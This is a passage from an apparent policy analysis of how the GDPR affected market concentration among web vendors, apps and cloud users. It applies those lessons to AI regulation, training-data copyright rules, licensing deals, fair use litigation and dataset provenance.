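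The concentration index for the EU sites showed no visible trend before the GDPR, then rose by 26 points from a base of 911, or about 3%. Google's share rose by half a percentage point, or 2.2% of its earlier share, and no other company made a significant overall gain. For sites aimed at other audiences, concentration had been rising all along and did not jump in May 2018. If Google had been growing regardless of the GDPR, the change should have appeared in both groups or started earlier.

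This is good evidence that Google's gain was not only a continuation of past growth, but Peukert and colleagues do not claim to have shown cause and effect. Sites outside the EU are an imperfect comparison group because many of them also cut the number of third-party domains they contacted, by 2.4% compared with 8.1% for EU sites.

The two estimates of the increase, 17% and 3%, are further apart than they look. Peukert and colleagues counted Google as one company, and the first-week jump in the French scans would have been even larger if counted that way. Part of the difference is timing, since they averaged over about six months, which included much of the rebound. Their data also came from computers in California, which may have received the American version of a page, so they argue that their estimates are a lower bound.

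Neither group could observe prices or what each site paid, so a company's share of connections is a rough guide to its share of revenue. The evidence on revenue is mixed. Johnson and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal analysis in which Google and Facebook both grew faster than Europe's digital advertising market in 2018. Peukert and colleagues made a rough calculation from company accounts and found no significant change in Google's advertising revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but a 14% fall in Facebook's European revenue.

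### Why sites preferred large vendors

The best-supported explanation is that sites considered large vendors safer. Under the GDPR, a site can be jointly responsible for what a vendor does with its visitors' data. A site that cannot check a vendor's practices can limit its risk by using fewer vendors and keeping those with the resources to handle a legal challenge.

Two patterns in Johnson and colleagues' data suggest that legal risk led sites to cut vendors. Concentration rose by 19% among vendors that probably used personal data but by less than 6% among the others. Sites with a small share of EU visitors also cut about twice as many vendors as sites with mostly EU visitors. The maximum fine is 4% of worldwide revenue, regardless of how much a site earns in Europe, so sites that earned little there still risked large fines and had less to lose by dropping vendors. Sites with no EU visitors,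 which the law did not cover, made smaller cuts.

Legal risk may also be why sites kept Google, but that is harder to prove. Johnson and colleagues note that Google may simply have had the better product. Keeping Google even took extra work in 2018, because neither Google nor Facebook had joined the industry's shared system for passing on users' consent choices, so sites had to send each of them a separate signal. The data show that buyers under legal pressure turned to large suppliers, but not whether they did so for legal safety or for quality.

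Another possible explanation is that consent rules can favour firms with a wide range of services, as Campbell, Goldfarb and Tucker argued in a 2015 paper, *Privacy regulation and market structure*. A person who uses Google for search, email and video can give permission for all of them at once, while a small specialist has to get separate permission for its own service. Peukert and colleagues think this helped Google, and found that vendors active in more kinds of service gained market share.

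Johnson and colleagues tested the idea more directly by comparing sites with and without a tool for requesting consent. Concentration rose by 25 points in both groups. They also cite a survey of 1,000 popular EU sites in which no site named its vendors in the first consent message, so few visitors could have rejected a vendor for being unfamiliar. Consent requests therefore do not explain the first-week increase.

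That result depends on how sites behaved in 2018. Many contacted vendors before asking for consent, and most of those that asked made it much easier to accept than to refuse. If regulators had enforced the consent rules strictly, people might have refused unfamiliar firms more often. The mechanism Campbell and colleagues described could still matter where users have a real choice.

There is little sign that fixed compliance costs raised concentration among web vendors by driving small ones out of business or deterring new ones. Vendors that left during the study accounted for about 2% of the original connections, and new vendors added about as many. The largest vendor to disappear from sites with mostly EU visitors had served only 101 of those sites. Google gained because sites chose it over vendors that were still in business.

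Uneven enforcement could also favour large firms, for example if regulators pursued easy targets and avoided long disputes with companies that have many lawyers. National authorities enforce the GDPR, and 21 of 30 reported lacking staff, money or technical resources. However, the published fines fall on firms of all sizes. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues collected 1,730 of them for *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024). A quarter were for less than €2,000 and fell on small businesses, while the largest, €1.2 billion, went to Meta. In the market for web vendors, where fines came late, weak enforcement explains the rebound better than it explains the initial increase.

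### Apps that left and apps that never launched

Fixed costs seem to have mattered more for mobile apps, because many apps earn very little. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps left the store in a typical quarter before the GDPR, and 600,000 left in the quarter when it took effect. The number available fell from 2.8 million at the end of 2017 to about 1.9 million a year later.

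Consumers probably lost little from these exits. The apps that left in the quarters around the deadline accounted for only about 3% of total usage and had been updated less often than other apps. Intrusive apps were also more likely to leave. Among apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to location or contacts, 30% left within a quarter, compared with 16% of apps that asked for none. Defenders of the GDPR can reasonably describe much of this as a clean-up.

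The fall in new apps is harder to dismiss. Janßen and colleagues estimate that quarterly launches fell by 47%. Whether this harmed consumers depends on how well developers can predict which apps will succeed. If they can predict this perfectly, a costly rule makes them cancel only the apps that few people would have used, and total usage of new apps hardly changes. If they can't predict it at all, usage should fall by about as much as launches.

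Janßen and colleagues found that usage of newly launched apps, relative to the number of Android users, fell by 45%, and the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%. So the missing apps would probably have been nearly as popular, on average, as the ones that did launch. Janßen and colleagues estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps, using a model that assumes the GDPR removes new apps at random. The estimate excludes any value people place on better privacy.

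The GDPR may not have caused the whole decline. App launches began to fall before the law applied, which Janßen and colleagues take as a sign that developers were preparing for it. Launches also fell in Apple's store, which they take as a sign that Google's own policies were not responsible. But a general slowdown in the app business could also explain both findings.

The attempt to find an unaffected group was inconclusive. In the year after the GDPR, 42% of apps from EU developers left the store, while the averages for developers in Israel, India, Japan, Korea, Russia and Taiwan ranged from 38% to 50%. Either the GDPR changed behaviour around the world, which is possible because it covers any app that serves people in the EU, or something else caused apps to leave everywhere.

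A 2019 survey of 650 German app developers provides more direct evidence. One in seven reported removing an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app that was already developed. One developer removed "several small apps completely in order to minimize the risk". The survey reached only developers still in business, so it may understate the effect. It confirms that the GDPR deterred some developers but cannot show that the regulation halved the number of new apps.

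The study also does not measure concentration. Removing apps that together had 3% of usage barely changes anyone's market share. The drop in launches could matter more over time, because established apps would face fewer challengers. That drop lasted longer than the changes among web vendors. About 60,000 new apps launched per quarter in 2020, compared with roughly 200,000 before the GDPR.

New firms may also have found it harder to raise money. Johnson and colleagues report that Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) found lower venture investment in EU technology firms in the short run after the GDPR. The effect varied with the strictness of national regulators, so an unrelated fall in European investment is a less likely explanation. But a short-run estimate cannot separate delayed investments from abandoned ones, and total investment does not show which firms later gained market share.

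### Higher data costs for small firms

The study with the best comparison group covers ordinary businesses that use cloud computing. Demirer and colleagues used a large cloud provider's records from 2015 to 2021 to compare firms that operated only in the EU with firms that operated only in the US, matched by industry and prior cloud use. The two groups had followed similar trends before the GDPR. Two years after it, the European firms stored 26% less data than the American ones and used 15% less computing.

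A cloud bill doesn't include the cost of handling deletion requests or the risk of a fine after a data breach. Demirer and colleagues therefore inferred this cost from the mix of data and computing that firms chose. In simplified form, their model is:

C/D = A × ((1 + λ)p_d / p_c)^σ

C is computing, D is stored data, and p_c and p_d are their prices. A stands for the firm's technology, σ measures how easily the firm can substitute computing for data, and λ is the extra cost that the GDPR adds to each unit of data. Demirer and colleagues assume that, without the GDPR, computing technology would have followed the same trend in Europe as in the US. Working back from the change they observed, they estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of data by 22% on average. If σ is 0.4, which is close to their estimates, that increase leads a firm to use about 8% more computing for each unit of data.

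The cost of data rose by 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and by 14% for the largest fifth. This cost grows with the amount of data a firm uses, so it is closer to the unit costs in Salop and Scheffman's model of raising rivals' costs than to a fixed cost, such as that of writing a safety plan.

The effect on total costs was small. Data made up 23% of what firms spent on data and computing, which together made up about 12% of a software firm's costs, so data alone was about 2.7%. Total production costs therefore rose by about 0.6% for software firms and 0.1% for manufacturers. Applying the same calculation to the difference of 15 percentage points between small and large software firms gives a gap of about 0.4% of total costs. A disadvantage of that size could reduce a small firm's profit but would rarely decide whether it survives.

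These figures leave out fixed costs, such as appointing a data protection officer. Surveys cited by Demirer and colleagues put the full cost of compliance at about $1.7 million for small and medium-sized firms and $70 million for large ones. At those costs, compliance takes a larger share of the smaller firm's revenue whenever the larger firm has more than about 41 times as much revenue. The study also excludes multinationals and covers only firms that were already using the cloud well before the GDPR, so it provides evidence on the running costs of established firms but not on whether new firms entered.

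Demirer and colleagues revised the study in February 2026. Its literature review still lists higher concentration in advertising among the GDPR's effects. It also cites two 2025 studies, by Lefrere and colleagues and by Miller and colleagues, which found that websites used fewer tracking tools after the law took effect.

One of the GDPR's aims was to reduce tracking, and privacy also improved in other ways. Peukert and colleagues found that the number of outside companies placing cookies (small files that can identify a returning visitor) on EU sites fell by 13%. This fall lasted longer than the general drop in vendors. The share of new apps that asked for a sensitive permission fell from about 50% to 44%, though part of that decline had begun earlier. These gains matter when judging whether the GDPR did more good than harm, but it could still have favoured large firms. The biggest vendors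 received a larger share of the data that sites still passed on.

### How far the precedent carries over to AI

In the web studies, the websites were the buyers and Google was a supplier. The closest match to a website in AI is a deployer, such as a bank that builds a customer service tool on another firm's model. If the law holds the bank responsible for a model it cannot inspect, the bank has the same reason as a website to choose a large supplier. A supplier can strengthen that reason by promising to cover its customers' legal costs. Deployers' preference for large suppliers could help the leading developers even at the frontier, where fixed compliance costs have little effect on entry.

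The GDPR is most comparable to AI rules that make deployers answer for their suppliers. The GDPR required sites to share less data, so many had to drop a vendor. Most AI rules require documents, tests and reports, which a deployer can obtain without using fewer suppliers. AI suppliers are also harder to replace. The average site had more than 14 vendors and could remove one by deleting some code, while a bank may depend on a single model. A new AI rule would probably affect the choice of supplier for new projects more than it would affect existing contracts. Comparing market shares one week before and after the rule would miss most of the effect on new projects.

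The consent channel has no close counterpart in the safety duties for AI models, which do not depend on each user's permission.

The GDPR has no minimum size threshold, as Jiménez Hernández notes in slides on the cloud research. A developer with one unprofitable app had to comply just as Google did. Laws aimed at frontier models apply only above a certain level of computing power or spending, which exempts most small developers. The wave of app exits is therefore a poor guide to the effects of those laws. It is more relevant to the EU's rules for high-risk applications and its basic duties for general-purpose models, which reach much smaller firms.

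A small developer exempt from legally required tests would save the cost of testing but might lose sales to developers whose models have passed. A hospital, for example, might prefer a tested model. This is a risk to look for in AI markets, but the GDPR studies can't show whether it would happen, because the law did not create a group of exempt vendors.

Many apps are cheap to make, so a few weeks of legal and technical compliance work can cost more than the app will earn. CEPS's estimates suggest that some high-risk AI applications are in a similar position, whereas The Future Society estimates that compliance is a tiny share of the cost of a frontier model. The fall in new apps is therefore a reason to worry about small AI applications, but it is weak evidence about whether new companies will be able to develop frontier models.

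In the cloud study, a 22% increase in the cost of data hardly affected most firms because data was a small part of their spending. Developers of large models may depend on data much more. If data made up 20% of a developer's costs and the developer could not use less of it, the same increase would raise its total costs by 4.4%, about seven times the effect on an average software firm. Rules on training data could therefore matter more to competition than the GDPR's effect on ordinary firms suggests, especially if small developers pay more for the same material.

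## Training-data registers, opt-outs and paid licences

Developers train language models mostly on copyrighted text. Depending on the country, the law may let copyright holders refuse this use, find out whether a developer used their work, or demand payment. Each right creates compliance work for developers, and a small firm may have to do nearly as much of it as a large one.

### What a developer has to do with each source

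Suppose a startup wants to train a language model for the European market. Much of its text will probably come from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and the rest from books, computer code and material it buys. The software to collect and clean this data costs about the same for a small collection as for a large one, while storage costs grow with the amount of data.

The startup then checks for opt-outs. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets a developer copy works it can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved the right. For online works, the owner must reserve it in a form that software can read. The usual form is robots.txt, a file on a website that lists which automated visitors may read which pages. One file can cover a million pages, so the cost of this check grows with the number of sites. An opt-out for a single photograph or song is much harder to respect, because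 copies may appear on hundreds of sites that allow copying, so the startup's software has to recognise the work itself.

The startup also records where each document came from and whether the owner had opted out at the time, since owners can change their minds later. Once the software is built, it does most of this automatically. Writing a public summary is mostly a fixed cost.

Finally, the startup pays for the works it isn't allowed to use for free, or removes them. Removing a work before training costs little, but there is usually no reliable way to remove it from a trained model, so the startup may have to retrain the model.

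The total cost is roughly:

C = F + sS + wW + m(n + p)

F is the cost of the software and the summary. S is the number of websites and W is the number of works that the developer must identify one by one, while s and w are the costs of checking each website and each work. The developer buys m licences at an average price of p, and the legal work for each licence costs n.

As an invented example, suppose F is $500,000 and there are 10 million sites at 10 cents each. The developer spends $1.5 million before buying any licences. If it must also identify 10 billion works at a tenth of a cent each, the total rises to $11.5 million.

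Even costs that grow with the amount of data take a larger share of a startup's revenue if it wants to match a leading developer's model, because it needs roughly as much data whatever its sales. If both firms spend $11.5 million, that is about 0.1% of revenue for one that earns $10 billion and 23% for one that earns $50 million. Most of these costs therefore depend little on a firm's revenue. The main exception is a firm with a narrow product, such as a model for one profession, which can manage with less data.

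### Disclosure rules and proposals to go further

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of new models to adopt a copyright policy that respects opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's template, a large developer must name the top 10% of the web domains it scraped, measured by the amount of content. A small or medium-sized developer can stop at 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Neither has to list individual works, so the total cost of documenting them is close to zero.

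California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure but no opt-outs or payments. Anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians must post a summary covering 12 points, including where the datasets came from, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal information. The law applies to developers of any size, including a firm that substantially modifies another company's model and may know little about the original training data. The summary should cost little to write. Litigation may cost more, because rights holders can use the summary to decide whom to sue.

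On March 10, 2026, the European Parliament voted 460 to 71 for a resolution calling for the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO) to manage an opt-out register and for developers to keep itemised records of the protected works they use. Parliament also wants voluntary collective licences for each sector, and it rejects a global licence in exchange for a flat-rate payment. The resolution is not law, and the Commission does not have to turn it into a proposal.

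The committee text behind the vote, the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), would extend the itemised list to deployers and to works a system retrieves while answering a question. If a developer's disclosure were incomplete, courts would presume the developer had used a claimant's work unless it proved otherwise. A developer that lost would pay the claimant's reasonable legal costs, and the EU could bar models that did not respect its copyright law.

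Under these proposals, wW could become the largest part of a developer's checking costs. The presumption would also be a particular problem for startups that rely on open datasets, many of which have incomplete licence records.

The UK's copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government consulted on a broader exception with an opt-out for rights holders. This was its preferred option at the time, but by March 2026 it no longer had a preferred option. India's commerce ministry proposed a mandatory licence in a December 2025 working paper. Under it, developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, owners could not refuse, and a central body would collect royalties based on developers' revenue.

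### What large developers have paid

No US statute lets copyright owners opt out of AI training. Developers in the US rely on fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's permission. To decide whether copying is fair, courts consider its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. Even so, several large developers have bought licences.

| Payer and recipient | Reported amount | What the payment covers |
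|---|---|---|
| OpenAI to News Corp | more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits | Training, and display of news in answers |
| Google to Reddit | about $60 million a year | Access to users' posts, including for training |
| Amazon to The New York Times | $20–25 million a year | Training, and display of articles and summaries |
| Anthropic to book authors and publishers | $1.5 billion, once | Settlement over past use of pirated books |

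The Wall Street Journal reported the News Corp and New York Times figures, and Reuters reported the Reddit figure. The settlement figure comes from Mills (2026), *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*.

A newcomer that bought all three continuing licences at these prices would pay about $130 million a year. In the Cournot model used earlier, where N is the number of firms in a market, this added cost would lower N + 1 by about 6% if the ordinary cost of entry were $1 billion, and by 34% if it were $100 million. The $20 million compliance cost in the earlier frontier example lowered N + 1 by 1%. If newcomers need such licences, the licences could be the most expensive part of compliance infrastructure.

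Small developers may not need paid licences, or may pay less for them. The prices cover permission to train and other services, such as a direct feed of new posts. An owner may also accept a lower price from a small firm rather than get nothing.

The $1.5 billion settlement is an even poorer guide to what a newcomer would have to pay. It came to about $3,100 per book, but it compensated owners for past piracy and did not license future training. In June 2025 the judge in that case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, had ruled that training on the books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. He also allowed Anthropic to scan printed books it had bought. Under that ruling, if buying and scanning a book costs $20, a newcomer could build a similar library of half a million books for $10 million, less than 1% of the settlement.

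### The argument that paying becomes a legal norm

In *Anticompetitive Acquiescence*, US law professors Lemley and Noti-Victor (2026) ask why developers pay for material they might be entitled to use for free. Their answer starts with the effect on the market, which they consider the most important question in a fair use case.

A model's output rarely copies a work closely enough to replace a sale, so copyright owners often argue that they lost a licence fee instead. That argument is stronger if other developers already pay such fees, so each deal may weaken the fair use defence for every developer. The leading developers trained their early models without licences and can now afford them, while a startup would have to pay before it had any sales. Lemley and Noti-Victor treat such licensing as a way of raising rivals' costs through legal precedent.

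They find a similar pattern in music. For almost a decade, established streaming services paid royalties they arguably did not owe, without contesting them. Congress then made the payments mandatory in the Music Modernization Act, with little controversy.

Lemley and Noti-Victor accept that a developer might sign a licensing deal just to reduce legal uncertainty. They doubt that this is the whole explanation, because the deals could weaken the same developers' defence in the dozens of lawsuits they are fighting. But developers also have an ordinary commercial reason to sign, since the deals give them access to paywalled archives and current news and the right to display articles, none of which fair use guarantees. Lemley discloses that he represents Anthropic and Stability AI in some of the pending cases, which gives him a stake in the question.

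Licensing deals that make entry more expensive can protect the leading developers even if nobody planned it, so motive matters less for entrenchment than for antitrust liability.

### Courts disagree about lost licence fees

The argument depends on courts treating lost training fees as harm to the market. Two federal judges refused to do so in June 2025, in *Bartz* and *Kadrey v. Meta*. Lemley and Noti-Victor attribute the developers' success partly to the lack of a licensing market when the lawsuits began. The judges' reasoning favours newcomers more than this explanation suggests, because they would not have counted the lost fees even if such a market had developed. However, both rulings were limited to the evidence in their own cases, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* points out, and other judges do not have to follow them.

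The first appeals court to consider AI training ruled against a newcomer. Three computer science students had founded Ross Intelligence to build a legal search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. A contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos for Ross, many with questions based on Westlaw's headnotes, which are short statements of the legal points in a judgment. On September 29, 2026, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) held for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc* that Ross's use of 2,243 headnotes was not fair use.

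The lower court had already counted harm to a potential market for training data, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Mills quotes the appeals court's finding that the market for licensing headnotes as training text "is rapidly developing". A newcomer can therefore lose a case partly because of harm to a market that is only starting to develop.

But Mills reports that the court's evidence for this market included Thomson Reuters's use of the headnotes to train its own products, and he mentions no deal between a publisher and a leading AI developer. The case supports the claim that a licensing market can hurt a newcomer, but it does not show that the leading developers' deals created that market. It also involved a direct competitor whose system did not generate text. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that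 copyright lawyers expect parties in other AI cases to test the reasoning soon.

Thomson Reuters had refused to sell Ross a licence, so price was not its only obstacle. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler, Ross argued at the appeal hearing that a refusal of permission does not count against fair use. More licensing deals elsewhere would not help a startup in this position, because it wants to compete with the firm that owns the material it needs.

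### Whether owners would sue a small developer

In July 2026, Jing, who previously investigated the AI industry at the US Federal Trade Commission, challenged another part of the argument in the online magazine ProMarket. She argued that a precedent hurts a small developer only if someone sues it, wins and collects the money. An owner who wants only compensation will sue if:

p × min(J, A) > c

Here p is the chance of winning, J is the amount the court would award, A is what the defendant can pay, and c is the cost of the lawsuit. Suppose a suit costs $5 million and has a 50% chance of winning $100 million. The owner can expect $50 million from suing a large developer but only $2 million from suing a startup with $4 million in the bank, so suing the startup isn't worth the cost.

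Jing points out that almost all the main copyright suits have been against well-funded firms. She also cites research on patent owners that make no products, which found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a company's cash roughly doubles its odds of being sued. This is good evidence about who gets sued, but lawsuit records leave out firms that gave in to a threatening letter and would-be founders who never started a company.

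Ross is a clear counterexample. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Ross closed its platform in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit. The appeals court ruled five years later, so Ross had to leave the market without losing a final judgment or paying damages. Jing also wrote that no owner would want to set an important precedent against a company that had folded during the case, but Thomson Reuters set such a precedent two months later.

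Thomson Reuters also stood to gain from stopping a competitor, which the formula leaves out. If the value of doing so is V, the owner sues when p × (min(J, A) + V) > c. With V at $20 million, suing the same startup is worth $12 million, above the $5 million cost. Jing's argument is therefore convincing for a novelist or a local newspaper but weak for an owner that sells its own AI products. More small developers may face such owners as publishers and software companies build AI tools from their archives.

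Investors may worry about a startup that trained without licences even if nobody would sue it today. Jing expects informed investors to know that copyright owners rarely sue firms with few assets, but investors back a startup because it may become large, and then it would be worth suing. Customers could also be cautious, as websites were after the GDPR, and prefer a supplier that can afford to cover copyright claims against them.

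New rules could also make small firms easier to sue. Jing accepts that collective licensing bodies could spread legal costs over many cases and bring standardised claims against small developers. In the example, the startup becomes worth suing for money alone once a case costs less than $2 million. The European Parliament's proposed presumption would raise p, and making the loser pay legal costs would lower c whenever the developer could afford them.

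The evidence for Lemley and Noti-Victor's argument is uneven. Leading developers have signed licensing deals, and one appeals court has counted an emerging licensing market against a newcomer. But no court is known to have ruled against a small developer because the leading developers had bought licences, and there is no direct evidence that they signed deals for that purpose.

### Whether data is a barrier in the first place

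Expensive licences would matter little if newcomers could do without the licensed material. Writers at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, have argued that data is not a barrier to entry. Their view is supported by the fact that any number of developers can train on the same public web page. Radsch, by contrast, argues that data advantages accumulate.

Each view fits a different kind of data. The need to collect public text has not kept out well-funded newcomers, as the OECD's count of 47 developers shows. But many of these developers began collecting data while access was fairly easy, so their success is weaker evidence that newcomers could enter under strict rules. User feedback and private archives are harder to copy than public text.

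Access to public text has also become more restricted. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined C4, a web dataset that many developers use. Within about a year, website owners had used robots.txt to fully restrict more than 5% of all its text and more than 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. A developer that copied those sites earlier may still have the text, while one that starts now has to respect the opt-outs and either buy licences or do without it.

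This head start has limits. Anthropic had to destroy its pirated files and pay for using them, and the European Parliament's committee wants the Commission to look at payment for past uses more generally. Lemley and Noti-Victor argue, however, that established developers are now large enough to afford back-payments and can keep running their existing models in the meantime. A newcomer has no income from existing models while it negotiates.

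Data also loses value as it ages, but at very different speeds. In a field experiment described by the economist Peukert, personalised news recommendations lost their entire benefit after a day and a half without new data on readers' clicks. News is an extreme case, though. Textbooks and computer code from 2022 can still teach a model grammar or programming, so an early collection may help with general abilities long after its facts are out of date.

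Platforms have an advantage that lasts longer, because their users keep producing new material. The terms of service for Google's YouTube and Meta's Facebook and Instagram give the companies broad rights to what users post, although privacy law may limit how they use it. Public Knowledge's *From AI to Antitrust* reports that members of Congress asked US antitrust agencies to investigate whether large technology companies' access to such content gives their AI systems an unlawful advantage.

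A duty to pay copyright owners would widen this gap. If the material needed for a competitive model cost $100 million to license, and a platform already had the rights to half of it, the platform would pay $50 million and a newcomer $100 million. The newcomer's extra $50 million would be a barrier to entry even under Stigler's narrow definition.

Exclusive contracts could be worse. Both Jing and Peukert warn that a developer could buy the only right to train on an important archive. Winning a fair use case would not help its rivals if they could not get the material. Not every deal is exclusive. Reddit, for example, has licensed its posts to both Google and OpenAI. But Peukert notes that early access or volume discounts can have an effect similar to exclusivity. Many deals are confidential, so it is hard to tell how common such terms are.

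### Ignoring private deals in fair use cases

Lemley and Noti-Victor want courts to give private licensing deals little weight when they decide whether AI training is fair use. They also want judges to examine settlements for harm to firms outside the case, as a court did in the Google Books dispute. The court rejected a settlement that would have set up a licensing scheme for scanned books, partly because it might harm competition. Google later won on fair use, so other firms could rely on the precedent without buying a licence.

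This remedy would cost startups the least, but authors would not be paid for training that courts considered fair use. It would also do little about exclusive access to private archives.

### Compulsory and collective licences

Peukert prefers a licence set by law. Developers would pay a regulated fee to train on copyrighted web material, and larger developers would pay more. An official body would adjust the fee over time, and existing collecting societies would distribute the money. All qualified developers would have access on the same terms, so no one could buy an exclusive right.

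The effect on entry depends on how the fee is calculated. Suppose each developer pays a share t of its revenue, as in India's proposal. If running costs are small compared with revenue, profit before fixed costs also falls by about t, and N + 1 is multiplied by √(1 − t). A 2% royalty lowers N + 1 by about 1% in markets of any size. A fixed fee of $1 million would lower it by about 9% where the ordinary cost of entry is $5 million and by almost nothing where that cost is $1 billion. A royalty on revenue is therefore a much smaller burden on small developers than a fixed fee, although it would take a larger share of profit from those with high running costs.

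This approach would also make a startup that could win a fair use case pay for something that is now free. A royalty on revenue raises little from a developer that gives its model away, unless the firms that use the model pay instead. Owners would lose the right to refuse, which the European Parliament wants to protect. Negotiated prices, which Parliament prefers, give owners more control but leave small developers with more of the legal work.

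Voluntary collective licensing would reduce that work. If 47 developers each negotiated with 1,000 publishers, they would need 47,000 contracts. If one society represented all the publishers, 1,047 would be enough, one for each publisher and one for each developer. Peukert lists early examples from the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States, the Copyright Agency in Australia and VG WORT in Germany. He is a member of VG WORT, which represents his interests as a rights holder.

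A licensing society that represents most copyright owners can charge high prices. The US music licensing organisations ASCAP and BMI operate under antitrust consent decrees. A similar body for AI training would need limits on its fees and a duty to serve small developers on fair terms. Otherwise it might replace thousands of negotiations with a single licence that startups couldn't afford, and make it cheaper to sue those that went without one.

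### A free central register and shared datasets

A free opt-out register could lower the cost of checking sources, especially if the EUIPO provided software for recognising works. The saving depends on how complete the register is. The European Parliament's committee wants earlier refusals to remain valid, so developers would still have to check each website unless the register included those refusals. The proposal allows the EUIPO to refer to other catalogues, which would help, but a list of links is less useful than a single file that software can search.

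A register could also lead more owners to opt out by making it easier. Developers would spend less on finding opt-outs but more on licences or replacement data. Small developers would benefit overall only if the savings exceeded the extra spending, which is hard to predict before owners start using the register.

Shared datasets could save more. If 47 developers each spent $11.5 million on the checks in the earlier example, they would spend about $540 million in total, largely to check the same web pages. A public body or a non-profit could do the work once and let everyone use the result.

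Common Corpus, a public dataset, offers developers about two trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of public-domain and openly licensed material without paid licences. Lemley and Noti-Victor think such material is too limited for a competitive model because it does not cover all subjects well. Two small models trained on a similar dataset, the Common Pile, performed about as well as Meta's 2023 Llama models of the same size. This makes them useful for many applications, but they are far behind the frontier.

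Developers can also train on web pages whose owners have not opted out. In September 2025, a group of Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model trained on about 15 trillion tokens. They removed data from sites that had opted out, even data collected before the opt-out. Apertus is good evidence that a developer outside the leading group can respect opt-outs at large scale, though it had public funding and did not match the best closed models.

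A vetted public dataset would save startups money only if they could rely on the vetting. If each developer remained fully responsible for every error in the dataset, a cautious one would repeat the checks. A legal safe harbour could protect developers that used an approved version and removed works when owners reported mistakes. The leading developers could add their private data to the same dataset, so they would keep part of their advantage even as the cost of entry fell.

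## Provenance records, content labels and supplier paperwork

A startup that trains on a vetted public dataset may still have to show its customers that it used the approved version and kept to its terms. To do so, it needs records that follow the data into the model, the product, and sometimes each image the product generates. Suppose a developer trains a model on a university's public dataset of medical questions, a software firm builds an app on the model, and a clinic uses the app to write a leaflet. The clinic can trace the leaflet back to the dataset only if the developer and the software firm both passed on the records they received.

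### Where licence records get lost

Many developers share datasets and models on the website Hugging Face and application code on GitHub, often under a permissive copyright licence such as MIT or Apache 2.0. These free licences let anyone use, change and redistribute the work, as long as they keep the licence text and copyright notice with it.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, checked how often those documents are present. They started from the 1.9 million models listed on Hugging Face in August 2025. They kept models with at least one "like", along with the models these derived from, if they had a known training dataset and appeared in the Python code of a GitHub project with at least one star. They also confirmed that the code loaded the model and did not just mention its name. This left 124,278 chains, each linking a dataset,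 a model and an application. In 28,724 of them, all three carried one of three common permissive licences.

An item counted as fully compliant if its files contained a copyright notice and the licence text, with at least a 90% match. By this test, 74.2% of the 16,408 GitHub applications complied, compared with 2.3% of the 1,015 Hugging Face datasets and 3.2% of the 4,077 models. The most likely reason is the design of the two sites. GitHub projects usually keep the licence in its own file, whereas Hugging Face users pick a licence label for the item's description page and often add nothing else. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 of the most-followed organisations, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, only seven complied, so lack of money doesn't explain the gap.

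Jewitt and colleagues then took the few datasets and models with complete documents and checked whether the models and applications built from them kept their copyright notices. The notice survived in 16 of 58 links from a dataset to a model (28%) and in 121 of 2,104 links from a model to an application (6%). The low second figure probably overstates how often developers break the terms, because an app can download a model from Hugging Face when it runs, without including a copy, and the duty to keep the notice mainly concerns copies. Lawyers also disagree about whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it, and Jewitt and colleagues do not try to settle that. But even where no terms were broken, a customer trying to trace the app's origins would find the record missing.

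Most models drop out of any such search much earlier. Only 7.1% of the 1.9 million models named a training dataset at all.

### What a duty to prove provenance would mean for open projects

A missing licence file is much easier for the model's publisher to fix than for anyone else. One popular small model for comparing sentences, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, lacked the full licence text, and the audit linked it to 907 applications. Its publisher could fix the record for all of them by adding one file. If the law put the duty on the applications instead, 907 developers might each have to write to the publisher, because they can't grant the permission themselves. Hugging Face could also insert the text automatically whenever a publisher selects a licence label.

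Proving where training data came from is much harder. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) reports the experience of 30 scholars and practitioners who work on open data. A web page may link to a Creative Commons licence that covers only a single borrowed photograph, and no software can reliably tell which part of the page the licence covers. The New York Public Library estimates that about 480,000 American books published between 1929 and 1989 are in the public domain because nobody renewed the copyright, but the titles are still unidentified.

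An open project can delete documents whose origin it cannot prove, and it loses little data if they make up 1% of the collection. If they make up half, the project has to choose between a much smaller dataset and manual checks. At ten minutes each, checking 200,000 documents would take about 33,000 hours, or 17 years of full-time work for one person. Many open projects also rely on volunteers and have no legal entity, so nobody can hire a lawyer or sign a guarantee on the project's behalf.

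A leading developer could pay for the checks or buy text from a publisher that guarantees its rights, and it may already own a clean collection. Google scanned a large share of the world's digitised books in partnership with libraries, and Baack and colleagues note that outsiders cannot get unrestricted bulk access even to the books Google considers free of copyright. A strict duty to prove provenance would make Google's collection more valuable. A duty that applied only to newly collected data would be far easier for open projects to meet, since software can record the source and date of each document as it arrives.

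### Labels on AI-generated content

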